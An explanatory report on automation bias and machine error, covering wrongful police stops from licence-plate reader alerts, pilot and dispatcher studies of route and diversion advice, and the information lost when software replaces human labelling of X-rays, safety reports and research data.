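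### What the Los Angeles review found

The Los Angeles review gives the clearest evidence about errors in the list. In August and September 2025, the department's cameras read plates 210.6 million times. The readers built into patrol cars produced about 50,180 alerts for 5,911 different plates. In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly, but further investigation found that the car wasn't stolen. In the same two months, alerts led police to recover 337 stolen cars, about two for every car wrongly listed as stolen.

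404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports the 161 cases as stops of innocent people. The Inspector General's report says only that officers investigated and found that the cars weren't stolen, not that they stopped every car. Some stops that followed alerts were certainly dangerous, since officers used high-risk tactics in 46 of the 68 that ended in arrests.

The Los Angeles Police Department blamed most wrong listings on delays outside its control, such as another police force or an owner failing to clear a recovered car. Such delays can leave a plate listed because not all entries expire automatically. Plates that officers enter by hand in the department's own list expire after three days, but the county sheriff's entries don't expire automatically. A plate in the state database stays there until the car is found and the force that entered the plate removes it.

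The records are too poor to give a reliable error rate. Officers can select only one outcome for each alert, and the software records "no action taken" if they select nothing. For 1,182 alerts, the outcome that officers selected didn't match what happened. The roof-mounted cameras record no outcomes. After the review, the department let its contract with Flock expire.

### When a wrong alert leads to a stop

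In April 2024, a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, read a 7 on Brandon Upchurch's plate as a 2, which triggered a stolen-car alert. Officers detained him at gunpoint, set a police dog on him and jailed him for several hours, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026). Da Costa's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap* reports that he later received a $35,000 settlement. In February 2026, after another misread digit, officers in Sherwood, Arkansas, held a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the car. The officers realised their mistake several minutes later.

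Both stops were commission errors and may fit the stricter definition of automation bias, since the real plate was on the car. It is unclear whether the officers never compared it with the listed plate or looked at it and saw what they expected. Reading a plate accurately can also be difficult during a tense stop.

In 2018, police stopped a rental car in Hercules, California, and held the driver and his brother at gunpoint. The car had been stolen and recovered, but officers hadn't updated the list of stolen vehicles. The plate matched the alert, so nothing the officers at the stop could see contradicted it. Only a call to the force that had listed the car, or to the rental company, might have exposed the mistake.

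In 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking. They had no plate number, so they searched Flock's records by the car's appearance. The system found a different red Alfa Romeo. Officers arrested all three people in it, even though police had evidence that the car had been five miles away at the time of the crime. One of the three spent nearly a month in jail.

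The Institute for Justice represents residents who are suing two cities over their plate readers, so it has an interest in finding errors. Yet it attributes only about a third of the first 27 cases it collected to machine error. In the rest, people had entered wrong information or misinterpreted what the system showed them. In nearly two-thirds of the 27 cases, officers pointed guns at people before realising their mistake.

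These cases show how errors lead to harm, but not how often. The Institute found them in press reports and court records, and a driver who is released after ten minutes may never appear in either. Local figures are rare, but the oversight board in Oak Park, Illinois, published reports on stops that followed Flock alerts. The Institute says that, in a typical reporting period, police released the driver in at least a third of these stops because of data problems.

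A wrong alert can also recur. If an officer puts an innocent person's plate on the list, every camera that reads it correctly will raise another alert until someone takes the plate off. The Institute reports that police repeatedly pulled over three Colorado drivers for this reason.

### Whether there is time to check

Roseville's procedure addresses both misreads and wrong listings. A dispatcher compares the photo with the listed plate and asks the force that listed it whether the car is still wanted. Officers then have to find the car, read the plate themselves and repeat it to the dispatcher. They may make a stop only after the department has confirmed an active criminal violation. The department says that no misread led to a stop. This claim comes from a page defending its use of the cameras, but the checks make it plausible.

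They are also practical in Roseville, because 1,427 alerts in two years is about two a day. Oakland's police received more than 1.09 million alerts in 2025, or about 3,000 a day, according to Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*. Officers left some stolen-vehicle alerts switched off because they didn't have the resources to respond. That spares innocent drivers some false alerts, but it also makes the police miss stolen cars that the cameras correctly identified.

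### Traffic control rooms

In a road-traffic control room, incident-detection software can monitor camera or sensor feeds for signs of trouble, such as a stopped vehicle, and alert an operator, who can check the scene and close a lane or change a speed limit. Stopped vehicles are rare among moving ones, so false alarms could easily outnumber real incidents here too.

Enforcement figures are a poor guide to how well these operators catch the software's mistakes. Jenoptik has ten business days to send a verified photo to the police in Victoria, but a driver stranded in a live lane may need help within minutes, so a missed incident is more urgent than a missed phone offence. To judge such a system, researchers would need to know how many incidents it misses, how many false alarms each operator receives, and how quickly operators notice unflagged incidents with and without the software. The audits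 and police reviews discussed here concern enforcement and provide none of these measurements.

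## How does machine advice affect pilots, dispatchers and air traffic controllers?

On simulated flights, professional pilots who saw a computer's suggestion early often overlooked factors missing from the software's calculations, such as the chance that a storm would stray from its forecast path. Suggestions also helped pilots find faster routes that used less fuel. Nearly all of this evidence comes from conventional software. Airlines now use machine-learning tools too, but the public figures mainly show how often dispatchers accept the advice and how much time it saves, not how often it is wrong.

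### Who decides what

Before a flight leaves, a dispatcher in the airline's control centre chooses its route and altitude and works out how much fuel it needs. The dispatcher then follows the flight and warns the crew about problems ahead, such as storms. In the United States, the dispatcher and the captain share responsibility for the flight. The crew flies the aircraft and can ask to change the route. Air traffic controllers, who keep aircraft apart, can approve or refuse the request.

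*Distributed Cooperative Problem Solving in the Air Traffic Management System* (Smith, McCoy and Orasanu, 2001) treats the choice of route as a problem that pilots, dispatchers and controllers solve together, each with only part of the information. A dispatcher may know which passengers will miss a connection, while the crew can see the clouds and the controller knows what other traffic is nearby. One of them may therefore catch a bad suggestion that another has accepted. But they don't all check for the same things. A controller who approves a new route has checked that it is clear of other aircraft, but not that it is the best way around a storm.

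### Three ways to plan around a storm

The most detailed experiments on flight-planning advice date from the early 1990s and were funded by NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). For *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) recruited 30 airline pilots who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They randomly assigned each pilot to one of three versions of a planning program and trained the pilots for about an hour and a half. The pilots then decided what to do about bad weather on four simulated flights while thinking aloud.

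All three versions showed maps of current and forecast weather and calculated the time and fuel that any route would need. They differed in who came up with the route:

- With sketching only, pilots built a route themselves by clicking on one navigation point after another.
- With suggestions on request, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
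- With automatic suggestions, the computer also displayed a route as soon as the case began, chosen to avoid all forecast turbulence and rain.

Pilots who received suggestions could still sketch their own routes. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose a particular route.

| Flight and route | Sketching only | Suggestions on request | Automatic suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
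| Portland to Chicago area: computer's route, close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet: efficient northern route | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio: poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans: shorter northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The computer's help was useful on the flight from Oakland. Four of the pilots who had to sketch their own routes went south of the storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group never looked at the wind map, so they didn't realise they would face strong headwinds on the southern route.

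On the flight from Portland, the computer's route was reasonable, but the pilots who sketched noticed a risk that most of the others missed. At one navigation point, they could turn south towards the destination, which would take them close to the storm, or stay further north. To choose the next leg, they had to zoom in on that part of the map, where they saw how narrow the gap was and wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Six of the ten chose a more cautious northern route.

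By contrast, 18 of the 20 pilots with access to suggestions looked at the computer's route on a map of the whole country and decided it looked fine. Smith, McCoy and colleagues' longer report on the same experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, quotes one pilot who had compared time, fuel, weather and passenger comfort but hadn't considered whether the storm might move: "I really can't see any better way I could plan it right now."

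The researchers had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they didn't foresee that this would happen on the Portland flight. They admit that, like the pilots, they hadn't thought hard enough about how uncertain the weather was.

### The poor route to San Antonio

The flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio was designed to test the effect of bad advice. Thunderstorms were scattered over a large area. The software treated the forecast as certain and suggested an eastern route between two severe storms, even though they could have grown and merged. It suggested a better route to the west if a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain. But the automatic suggestion used the strictest limits, so pilots who received it saw the eastern route first.

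This was model bias in the sense used here, even though nobody had trained the software on data. Its errors would be most serious where the weather was hardest to predict.

Smith and colleagues state that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. Four out of ten pilots accepted it with automatic suggestions, compared with one out of ten with sketching only. If the design made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 30% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence. The difference on the Portland flight is much less likely to be due to chance.

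The pilots who accepted the computer's poor route didn't simply approve it because it was displayed. Nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who could only sketch and three of those who could ask for suggestions. Several found the western route but rejected it solely because it crossed moderate turbulence at some altitudes late in the flight. They had no other option in mind, so they went back to the computer's route, apparently without considering how uncertain the weather around it was.

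These pilots thus treated the early suggestion as the route they would fly unless they found something better, and a single fault was enough for them to reject the alternative. One of them compared the suggested route with the original before he looked at any weather information. He chose the suggested route, but said in the debriefing that he would have preferred the western one.

Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation for this, because it doesn't help a designer decide what to change. The choices can still count as automation bias under the stricter definition given earlier, since the weather maps contained the evidence against the route.

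Making pilots plan the route themselves did not always prevent poor choices. One pilot in the sketching group chose the same eastern route without any suggestion, because he picked each navigation point separately and never compared the whole route with a western one. Another went east around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than on the sensible western route. Some pilots planned the first part of the flight from the forecast map when they should have used the current one, apparently without realising which they were looking at.

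The New Orleans flight had no clearly right route. A third of the pilots went south of an isolated storm because it was drifting north-east, although this took three minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel. A pilot who turns down the computer's shorter route in such a case may simply put more weight on safety than the software does.

### The same test with dispatchers

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes repeating the experiment with 27 dispatchers, who plan routes every day and so might spot a poor one more easily. Drawing on both the pilots and the dispatchers, Smith (1997) reports in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* that an early suggestion affected how they assessed the situation as well as how they judged the alternatives. A poor suggestion could strongly influence them to make a poor decision.

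Brittle software works in the situations its designers foresaw and fails in others. The usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person. This works best if the person judges the situation independently of the software, and these experiments suggest that people do so less when they see the software's advice first.

### In the cockpit

Cockpit alerts are a simpler test, because the crew can often check them against other instruments. Even so, most pilots in the simulated flights described earlier shut down an engine after a false fire message. Mosier and colleagues' 1998 study found that pilots, when explaining their decisions, tended to remember seeing other expected signs of the problem that had not been there. These pilots may sincerely believe that they checked, so pilots' own accounts are a poor guide to whether they did. The alerts in this research came from conventional systems.

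A more recent paper, *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), tested whether software could help pilots without recommending anything. Thirty-two pilots from four German airlines flew a simulated Airbus A320 and had to choose an airport to divert to when something went wrong. A tablet beside the simulator listed nearby airports with their runways, weather and flight times.

Eight pilots had only this list. Another eight also received up to three recommended airports once the emergency began. A third group had what the researchers call continuous support, in which the software highlighted possible problems at each airport in yellow or red throughout the flight but never recommended an airport. The remaining eight had these highlights during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

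In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before the flight was due to land there. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. It took no account of traffic, although many other Hamburg flights would also be diverting to Hanover. The researchers had told the pilots that the software used only the information in the table.

One of the eight pilots with the plain list chose Hanover without considering the traffic. Six of eight did so with recommendations, four with continuous support and three with both. The difference between recommendations and the plain list is unlikely to be due to chance. With groups of eight, the other differences are too small to show whether continuous support is safer than recommendations.

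In the group with recommendations, only two pilots thought of the traffic, and both had ignored the recommendations and started from their own options. That fits the earlier finding about pilots who had to sketch, although people who think independently may also be more likely to remember traffic. One pilot compared the problem to a conversation between colleagues, in which a captain who names a favourite airport first is likely to get the first officer's agreement instead of a second opinion.

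Highlights can mislead too. The software marked Berlin's slightly wet runways in red. Pilots with the plain list dismissed them in a few words or didn't mention them. One pilot with continuous support agreed that the wet runways were harmless but said the red marking was the reason for considering Hanover.

Recommendations didn't clearly save time compared with continuous support, because pilots still had to check them. In a medical emergency, pilots who had both continuous support and recommendations decided about 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone, though the evidence for this difference is weak. Many of them had already planned for an urgent diversion, so the recommendation only confirmed their choice.

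The researchers call the system AI, but its recommendations came from a scoring formula that they tuned by hand. The formula combined so many criteria that a pilot would have struggled to work out why it made a particular recommendation, as they would with a learned model. We can therefore learn something from the study about opaque advice, but not about the kinds of error that a learned model makes.

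The researchers disclosed that Hanover was filling up only to pilots who said they would ask about traffic or who had considered it and expected no problem. Pilots who never thought of traffic received no warning, although in a real diversion an air traffic controller might well have told them.

### Advice for controllers

A controller has less time than a dispatcher and handles many aircraft at once. Software can predict that two of them will pass too close to each other and suggest a change of course or altitude. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (National Research Council, 1998) gives a reason to want such help, listing noticing rare, unexpected events and projecting flight paths forward in time among the things controllers do poorly. It lists creative problem-solving and negotiation with colleagues and pilots among their strengths.

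Because controllers are poor at noticing rare events, they would also find it hard to supervise reliable software, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators.

In a 2005 simulation study by Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman, experienced controllers performed better with a reliable aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was imperfect, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. These professionals showed the same pattern of omission errors that Skitka found among students.

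Controllers can also reject advice that would have worked. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn recorded how controllers resolved simulated conflicts, and later presented some of those solutions to the same controllers as computer advice. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often, and responded faster, than when the advice was a colleague's different solution. A controller may therefore reject advice only because they would have resolved the conflict differently. Designers could increase acceptance by matching advice to each controller's habits, but the software would then be less likely to correct bad ones.

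The National Research Council also uses a ten-level scale to consider how much of a decision to hand over to a computer. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out that action if the controller approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the controller vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10 the computer acts alone. The council recommends lower levels for decisions whose results are uncertain or risky. For example, passing an aircraft to the next controller has a predictable result, but an instruction to a pilot may not, because the pilot may be unable to follow it or may follow it incorrectly.

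### What a 32% acceptance rate shows

Flyways is a machine-learned tool that helps dispatchers at Alaska Airlines plan routes. Airspace Intelligence, a company whose founders had worked on self-driving vehicles, developed it after watching the dispatchers at work. Kwon, a science journalist, reports in Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans* that each dispatcher typically had about 20 flights to plan and had to collect information from many websites, and that choosing a ready-made route was quicker than creating a custom one.

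Flyways looks for patterns that connect weather and traffic data with dispatchers' past decisions. When it finds a possible improvement, such as a small course change that would save seven minutes, it alerts the dispatcher. The dispatcher decides whether to use each suggestion and still submits the flight plan to the FAA.

During a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, dispatchers accepted 32% of the software's suggestions. Alaska began licensing the software in January 2021. By the airline's calculation, the software saved an average of 2.7 minutes per flight between January and September 2022.

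The 32% acceptance rate suggests that dispatchers weren't approving everything they saw, but it doesn't show whether they accepted the right suggestions. Suppose a program makes 1,000 suggestions, 700 good and 300 poor, and dispatchers at each of two airlines accept 320 of them. The rate would be 32% at both airlines, even if dispatchers at the first were good at telling good suggestions from poor ones and those at the second couldn't tell them apart at all.

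| | First airline | Second airline |
|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions accepted | 310 | 224 |
| Poor suggestions accepted | 10 | 96 |
| Acceptance rate | 32% | 32% |
| Share of accepted suggestions that were poor | 3% | 30% |

The first airline's dispatchers also rejected 390 good suggestions, so even people who are skilled at rejecting bad advice can reject a lot of good advice.

The acceptance rate doesn't reveal model bias either. The 300 poor suggestions could be spread over all flights, or nearly all of them could be for flights near summer thunderstorms. Breaking the rate down by weather would help only if dispatchers rejected poor suggestions more often than good ones. If they accepted both equally often, the rate would be the same in all weather.

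A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that advice changed anyone's decision. In Zhang's medical emergency scenario, a passenger had a heart attack on a flight from Tenerife to Munich, and the software recommended Casablanca. All 16 pilots who received the recommendation chose Casablanca, but so did seven of the eight who had only the plain list. Most of the 16 would presumably have chosen it without the recommendation.

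Acceptance also matters because Flyways learns from it. When dispatchers dismiss a suggestion, the software prompts them for the reason. Kwon reports that some of the data have to be filtered out so that the software doesn't simply copy dispatchers' choices. Filtering is sensible, but it can't fully solve the problem of selective labels. An airline can measure how long a flight took on the route it flew, but not how long it would have taken on the route the dispatcher turned down. If dispatchers wrongly avoid a certain kind of route, there will be little flight data to show that it works. If they accept a certain kind of poor suggestion because they have no time to check it, the software may learn to make more of them.

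### Newer tools in airline control centres

Suppliers are now offering AI for more of the control centre's work. In *AI is an answer. The outcome depends on your objective* (2026), Alexandre Decombaz, a technology chief at the aviation IT company SITA, describes two uses. SITA's OptiFlight evaluates hundreds of thousands of possible flight paths to save fuel. AI can also analyse years of past disruptions and their outcomes to propose ways to handle a new one. SITA says that 79% of airlines rank generative AI and language models as a top investment priority, but this doesn't show how many use the technology to run flights.

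Decombaz says that fixed rules separate from the model block any recommendation that falls outside safe limits. The company also won't use AI to estimate an aircraft's remaining fuel between data messages, because a wrong figure could mislead dispatchers. These are good precautions, but a recommendation can be poor without breaking a rule. The eastern route to San Antonio satisfied the strictest limits on turbulence and rain because the computer tested it against a forecast it treated as certain.

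Selective labels also affect records of past disruptions, so advice based on those records may be flawed in a less visible way. If staff used to protect certain routes at the expense of others, a model could learn to do the same. Decombaz gives no error rates, so his account doesn't show whether this happens.

### What accidents show

The best-known aviation automation accidents involve conventional systems. In February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed just short of the runway at Amsterdam, killing nine people. A faulty altimeter indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground, so the automatic throttle reduced the engines to idle. The crew noticed the loss of speed too late. This resembles an omission error, but the throttle was controlling the engines, not advising the pilots.

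Rejecting a machine's advice can be just as deadly. In July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. An automatic warning system told the crew of a Russian airliner to climb, but a controller had told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The other aircraft's warning system had told its crew to descend, and they did. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board both.

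There is no known case of investigators attributing an airline accident to machine-learned advice. This is only weak evidence that such advice is safe, because the tools are fairly new and a poor route is more likely to waste fuel or take passengers through turbulence than to cause a crash. To show that the advice contributed to an accident, investigators would need records of the route flown, what the software had suggested and what else the dispatcher could see at the time.

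## What is lost when machines take over human labelling and review?

When software takes over labelling or review, an organisation usually loses the reasons behind each label, most signs of doubt or disagreement, and the person who could have answered questions about the label. It can now rerun and test the work on a scale that people could not match, but it learns little from those tests unless people still label a random sample of the records. Without that sample, labels that are about 97% accurate can make the group with fewer accidents or illnesses appear to have more.

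People label the examples that a model learns from. They code incoming records by sorting free text, such as incident reports, into categories that others can count. They also review a system's output before it takes effect. Software can take over any one of these jobs and leave the others to people.

### Chest X-ray labels without radiologists

In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two consultant radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals. Each marked every finding as negative, uncertain or positive, without seeing the patient's history or the original report. A senior radiologist then settled their disagreements.

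This work produced two opinions on each finding and left 248 findings marked uncertain. The senior radiologist was also available to explain the disputes, and said that many came from judging an image without the patient's history. For example, radiologists often need the history to choose between "lung opacity", which covers any area that looks denser than it should, and "consolidation", which means that something has filled the air spaces.

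Most large public collections of chest X-rays use software to label the images. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, two US collections with about 600,000 images between them, take their labels from reports that radiologists wrote while treating patients. A program called the CheXpert labeller searches each report for a list of findings, using rules that people wrote. The program can misread negative statements. For example, it labelled one MIMIC-CXR X-ray as showing pneumonia, although the report concluded "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

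In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) asked two radiologists to check the labels on 120 images from each collection. The radiologists agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels. At least one of them rejected the label on 70 of the CheXpert images, and in 64 of those cases the original report supported the radiologist. Most of these errors therefore arose when the program turned the report into a label. The collections as a whole may be more accurate than this, because the sample gave equal weight to six categories, including some that are hard to see on an X-ray.

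The researchers could trace the errors only because both collections include the reports. The reports and labelling program behind ChestX-ray14, another widely used collection, are not public, so outsiders can't make the same comparison there.

Newer language models make fewer mistakes of this kind. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), one such model extracted labels from reports on arm and shoulder X-rays with at least 98% accuracy, but it found only some of the cases that people had marked as uncertain. This had no significant effect on the diagnostic models that the researchers trained, so the lost uncertainty may matter less for training a model than for a person who later wants to know which labels to distrust. However, according to *Rep-GLS* (2025), turning a radiologist's "possible" into yes or no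 creates systematic errors, because the errors fall on the doubtful cases.

Better labelling software can't recover what a radiology report leaves out. If a report doesn't mention a finding, researchers typically count it as absent, according to *VisualCheXbert* (2021). But a radiologist may leave out something visible because it doesn't matter to the patient's treatment.

Fytas and colleagues measured this loss separately from software errors by having the same two radiologists label the written reports. Of the 794 findings labelled positive from the images, 469 (59%) were labelled negative from the reports. Of the 618 labelled positive from the reports, 245 (40%) were labelled negative from the images. An older study of 1,000 X-rays, *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), found a similar conflict in both directions.

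The people who wrote the reports knew the patients' histories, but the people who labelled the images did not, so neither set of labels is simply the truth. The choice between them can decide which model looks best. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, Fytas and colleagues ranked a group of the strongest models in the study by how well they matched each set of labels. The two rankings were only weakly correlated (about 0.21), so a hospital could easily buy a different product depending on which labels the tests used.

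### How to measure disagreement between people

The usual measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two radiologists each mark 10 of 100 X-rays as showing atelectasis, but only four X-rays are marked by both. They agree on these four and on the 84 that neither marked, so their observed agreement is 88%. If each had picked ten X-rays at random, they would agree on about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

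Fytas and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa that counts a disagreement between "positive" and "negative" as worse than one involving "uncertain". For the four findings they studied most closely, kappa ranged from 0.15 for atelectasis to 0.67 for fluid around the lungs when radiologists read the images, and from 0.80 to 0.94 when the same radiologists read the reports.

High agreement between people who read the same sentence shows only that the sentence is clear, not that labels taken from reports are better than labels taken from images. For consolidation, the report readers agreed with each other almost perfectly (0.94), but their labels barely matched those from the images (about 0.22).

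In the example of 100 X-rays, a machine would give each image one label, so its labels wouldn't show which 12 the radiologists had disagreed on. Running the same program again wouldn't help, because a program that always gives the same output for the same image has a kappa of 1 with itself, however inaccurate it is. Researchers can run several different models and record where their outputs differ, but those may not be the cases that people find doubtful.

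A single human label can hide just as much. Suppose a hospital merges two radiologists' opinions into one label and publishes only that. It could count a finding as present if either radiologist saw it, or only if both did. For atelectasis in the Cambridge images, the first rule matched the senior radiologist's decisions closely (a kappa of about 0.90), while the second matched them poorly (0.21). With human labels, though, the separate opinions exist, so the hospital could keep them.

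### Coding aviation safety reports

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports of incidents and hazards. Its analysts assign each report one of 18 primary problems. According to *The record is part of the task* (2026), they also write a synopsis, sometimes using information that doesn't appear in the public record. They merge reports about the same event, remove details that could identify people or airlines, and choose which reports to analyse in depth.

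Researchers have already tested software that predicts from a report's text which category the analysts would assign. If such software replaced the analysts, it might assign only the category, and no one would merge reports of the same event or write synopses. Without merging, the statistics could be distorted, since a near miss reported by both crews would count as two. Software could learn these tasks too, but someone would have to recognise that the analysts had been doing them.

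A category also leaves out much of what makes a report useful. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) points out that a category doesn't necessarily identify the safety concepts in a report or how they relate. For example, a warning light might distract one crew from their altitude, while a rushed descent might make another crew overlook the light. Both incidents could end up in the same category, although preventing them would require different changes.

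The analysts' work isn't fully transparent either. One analyst's choice among 18 categories hides disagreement just as a machine's does, and outsiders can't see all the information behind it. But NASA can ask analysts why they put a report in one category when it seemed to fit two.

A language model may be as good as many human annotators at the narrow task of choosing a category. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) reports that on many fairly objective labelling tasks, language models can match or outperform crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks online. However, models can favour the options that come first in a list. With 18 categories, this could inflate the first few in every year's statistics. An agency could detect the problem by shuffling the list and running the model again on the same reports. The test would be much harder to repeat with analysts,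 who would remember some of the reports and might take months to reread them.

### Traffic photos that nobody sees

In traffic enforcement, software has taken over most of the first review. In Queensland, for example, it ruled out about 99% of its assessments in 2024.

A person who rejects a photo can record a reason or a doubt, and a supervisor can ask about it later. When software discards a photo, it may only record a score and add one to a total. If the system's operator also deletes the photo, nobody can check the decision.

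People review only the photos that the software flags, which is another case of selective labels. They learn how often the software raises a false alarm, but nothing about the offences it misses. If it often failed to detect phones through steeply sloping windscreens, drivers of those cars would receive fewer fines and look more law-abiding in the statistics.

Automatic discarding protects drivers' privacy, because no stranger looks into most of their cars. Checking a small random sample of discarded photos would preserve most of that privacy. If one discarded photo in 1,000 showed an offence, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten offences. That would be enough to estimate how often the software misses offences, but too few to compare different kinds of car.

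### People who check a machine's suggestions

Many organisations try to keep some human judgement by having software suggest labels and asking people to correct them. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this arrangement with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to decide whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

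Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections, accepting more wrong figures but also rejecting fewer right ones. The extra work did not clearly change overall accuracy, which was 68% for those who had to type and 66% for the others. That small difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

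The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong year or type of emissions, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules about which emissions count. In a similar hospital task, people might reliably correct a mistyped measurement but approve a diagnosis that doesn't meet the definition of the disease.

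People who were more sceptical of AI did better, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three right ones. The second result is surprising given what Nourani and colleagues found about first impressions, but ten tables may have been too few to show such an effect.

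Nobody in the experiment did the task without suggestions, so we can't tell how many errors the suggestions caused and how many the participants would have made anyway. The rules were difficult for people with no training in emissions accounting, and specialists might have caught more errors.

We can learn little from a record of human approval. In one study, participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones, and a click on "correct" looks the same whether or not the person understood the rule. Adding a second checker may help less than it seems to. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators can overstate the quality of their labels when they have all seen the same suggestion. They also cite earlier research which found that people's errors were more systematic, and less random, when they corrected suggested labels than when they worked alone.

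### How accurate labels can reverse a comparison

Random annotation errors tend to make differences harder to detect, while systematic errors can make them appear in the wrong direction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that annotation errors can lead to wrong conclusions even when accuracy and agreement are high.

Suppose an agency has 100,000 records from each of two groups, such as two types of aircraft, and wants to know how often an event occurs. The true rate is 5% in group A and 8% in group B. A machine labels all the records. Its specificity is 99% in both groups, so it wrongly reports an event in 1% of the records without one. Its sensitivity is 90% in group A but 50% in group B, perhaps because the people who write group B's records describe the event in words the machine doesn't recognise.

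| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Real events | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Real events that the machine finds | 4,500 | 4,000 |
| Other records that it labels as events | 950 | 920 |
| All records that it labels as events | 5,450 | 4,920 |
| Event rate according to the labels | 5.45% | 4.92% |

The machine labelled 96.8% of all the records correctly, yet its labels show events as more common in group A when they are actually much more common in group B.

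Checking only the records that the machine labelled as events would not reveal the problem. People would confirm 83% of them in group A and 81% in group B, so the machine would seem about equally reliable in both. Removing the false alarms would leave event rates of 4.5% and 4.0%, which still rank the groups in the wrong order. The events the machine missed are among the records nobody checked, just as missed offences are among the photos a traffic camera discards.

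Now suppose that people label a random sample of 2,000 records from each group, without seeing the machine's labels. In a typical sample, they would find 100 events in group A and 160 in group B. Comparing the labels would show that the machine found 90 of the 100 events in group A but only 80 of the 160 in group B. The sample would also give the right event rates, 5% and 8%. The difference of 3 percentage points has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

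The agency can then use the sample to correct the machine's labels for all the records:

corrected rate = machine's rate in all records + (people's rate in the sample − machine's rate in the sample).

For group B, this gives 4.92% + (8.00% − 4.92%) = 8.00%, and for group A, 5.45% + (5.00% − 5.45%) = 5.00%. The sample alone gives the same answers in this simplified example, but a real sample differs from the full set of records by chance, and the machine's labels help to correct some of that difference. They reduce the margin of error from about 1.0 to 0.5 points in group A, but only from about 1.2 to 1.0 in group B, where the machine is less accurate.

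The sample has to be large enough. With 100 records from each group, people would expect to find five events in group A and eight in group B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The people checking the records must also be right. If they overlooked the same half of the events in group B as the machine did, they would report 5% for group A and 4% for group B, confirming the machine's mistake.

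### What happens to the conclusions of real studies

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, ran a simulation that shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide. In it, a researcher uses AI to search the notes of 10,000 patients for a side effect of a new antibiotic. The drug truly multiplies the odds of the side effect by about 2.7. The table shows what the researcher would conclude with each of three labellers.

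| Labeller's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | × 1.9 |
| Misses more cases among patients on the new drug | 93.6% | × 1.4 |
| Misses more cases among the other patients | 93.8% | × 4.2 |

Of the three labellers, the least accurate gives the estimate of the drug's risk that is closest to the truth on the log-odds scale the researchers used. The other two have almost the same accuracy as each other, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look much more dangerous.

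Yang and Wang also relabelled the data from two published studies. In a trial of a reading programme for young schoolchildren, the estimated effect on writing was 0.44 when human graders scored the children's essays and between 0.19 and 0.35 when eight language models scored them. The model whose scores best matched the human graders' did not give the estimate closest to theirs. In a study of Russian state television, labels from some models reproduced the finding that reports tended to credit officials with good economic news, while labels from others suggested that the reports tended to blame officials for bad news.

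In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested the problem on a larger scale. They had 18 language models produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published social science studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, most often by missing a real effect. The risk was no lower on tasks where human annotators agreed, so high human agreement does not show that a model can safely take over.

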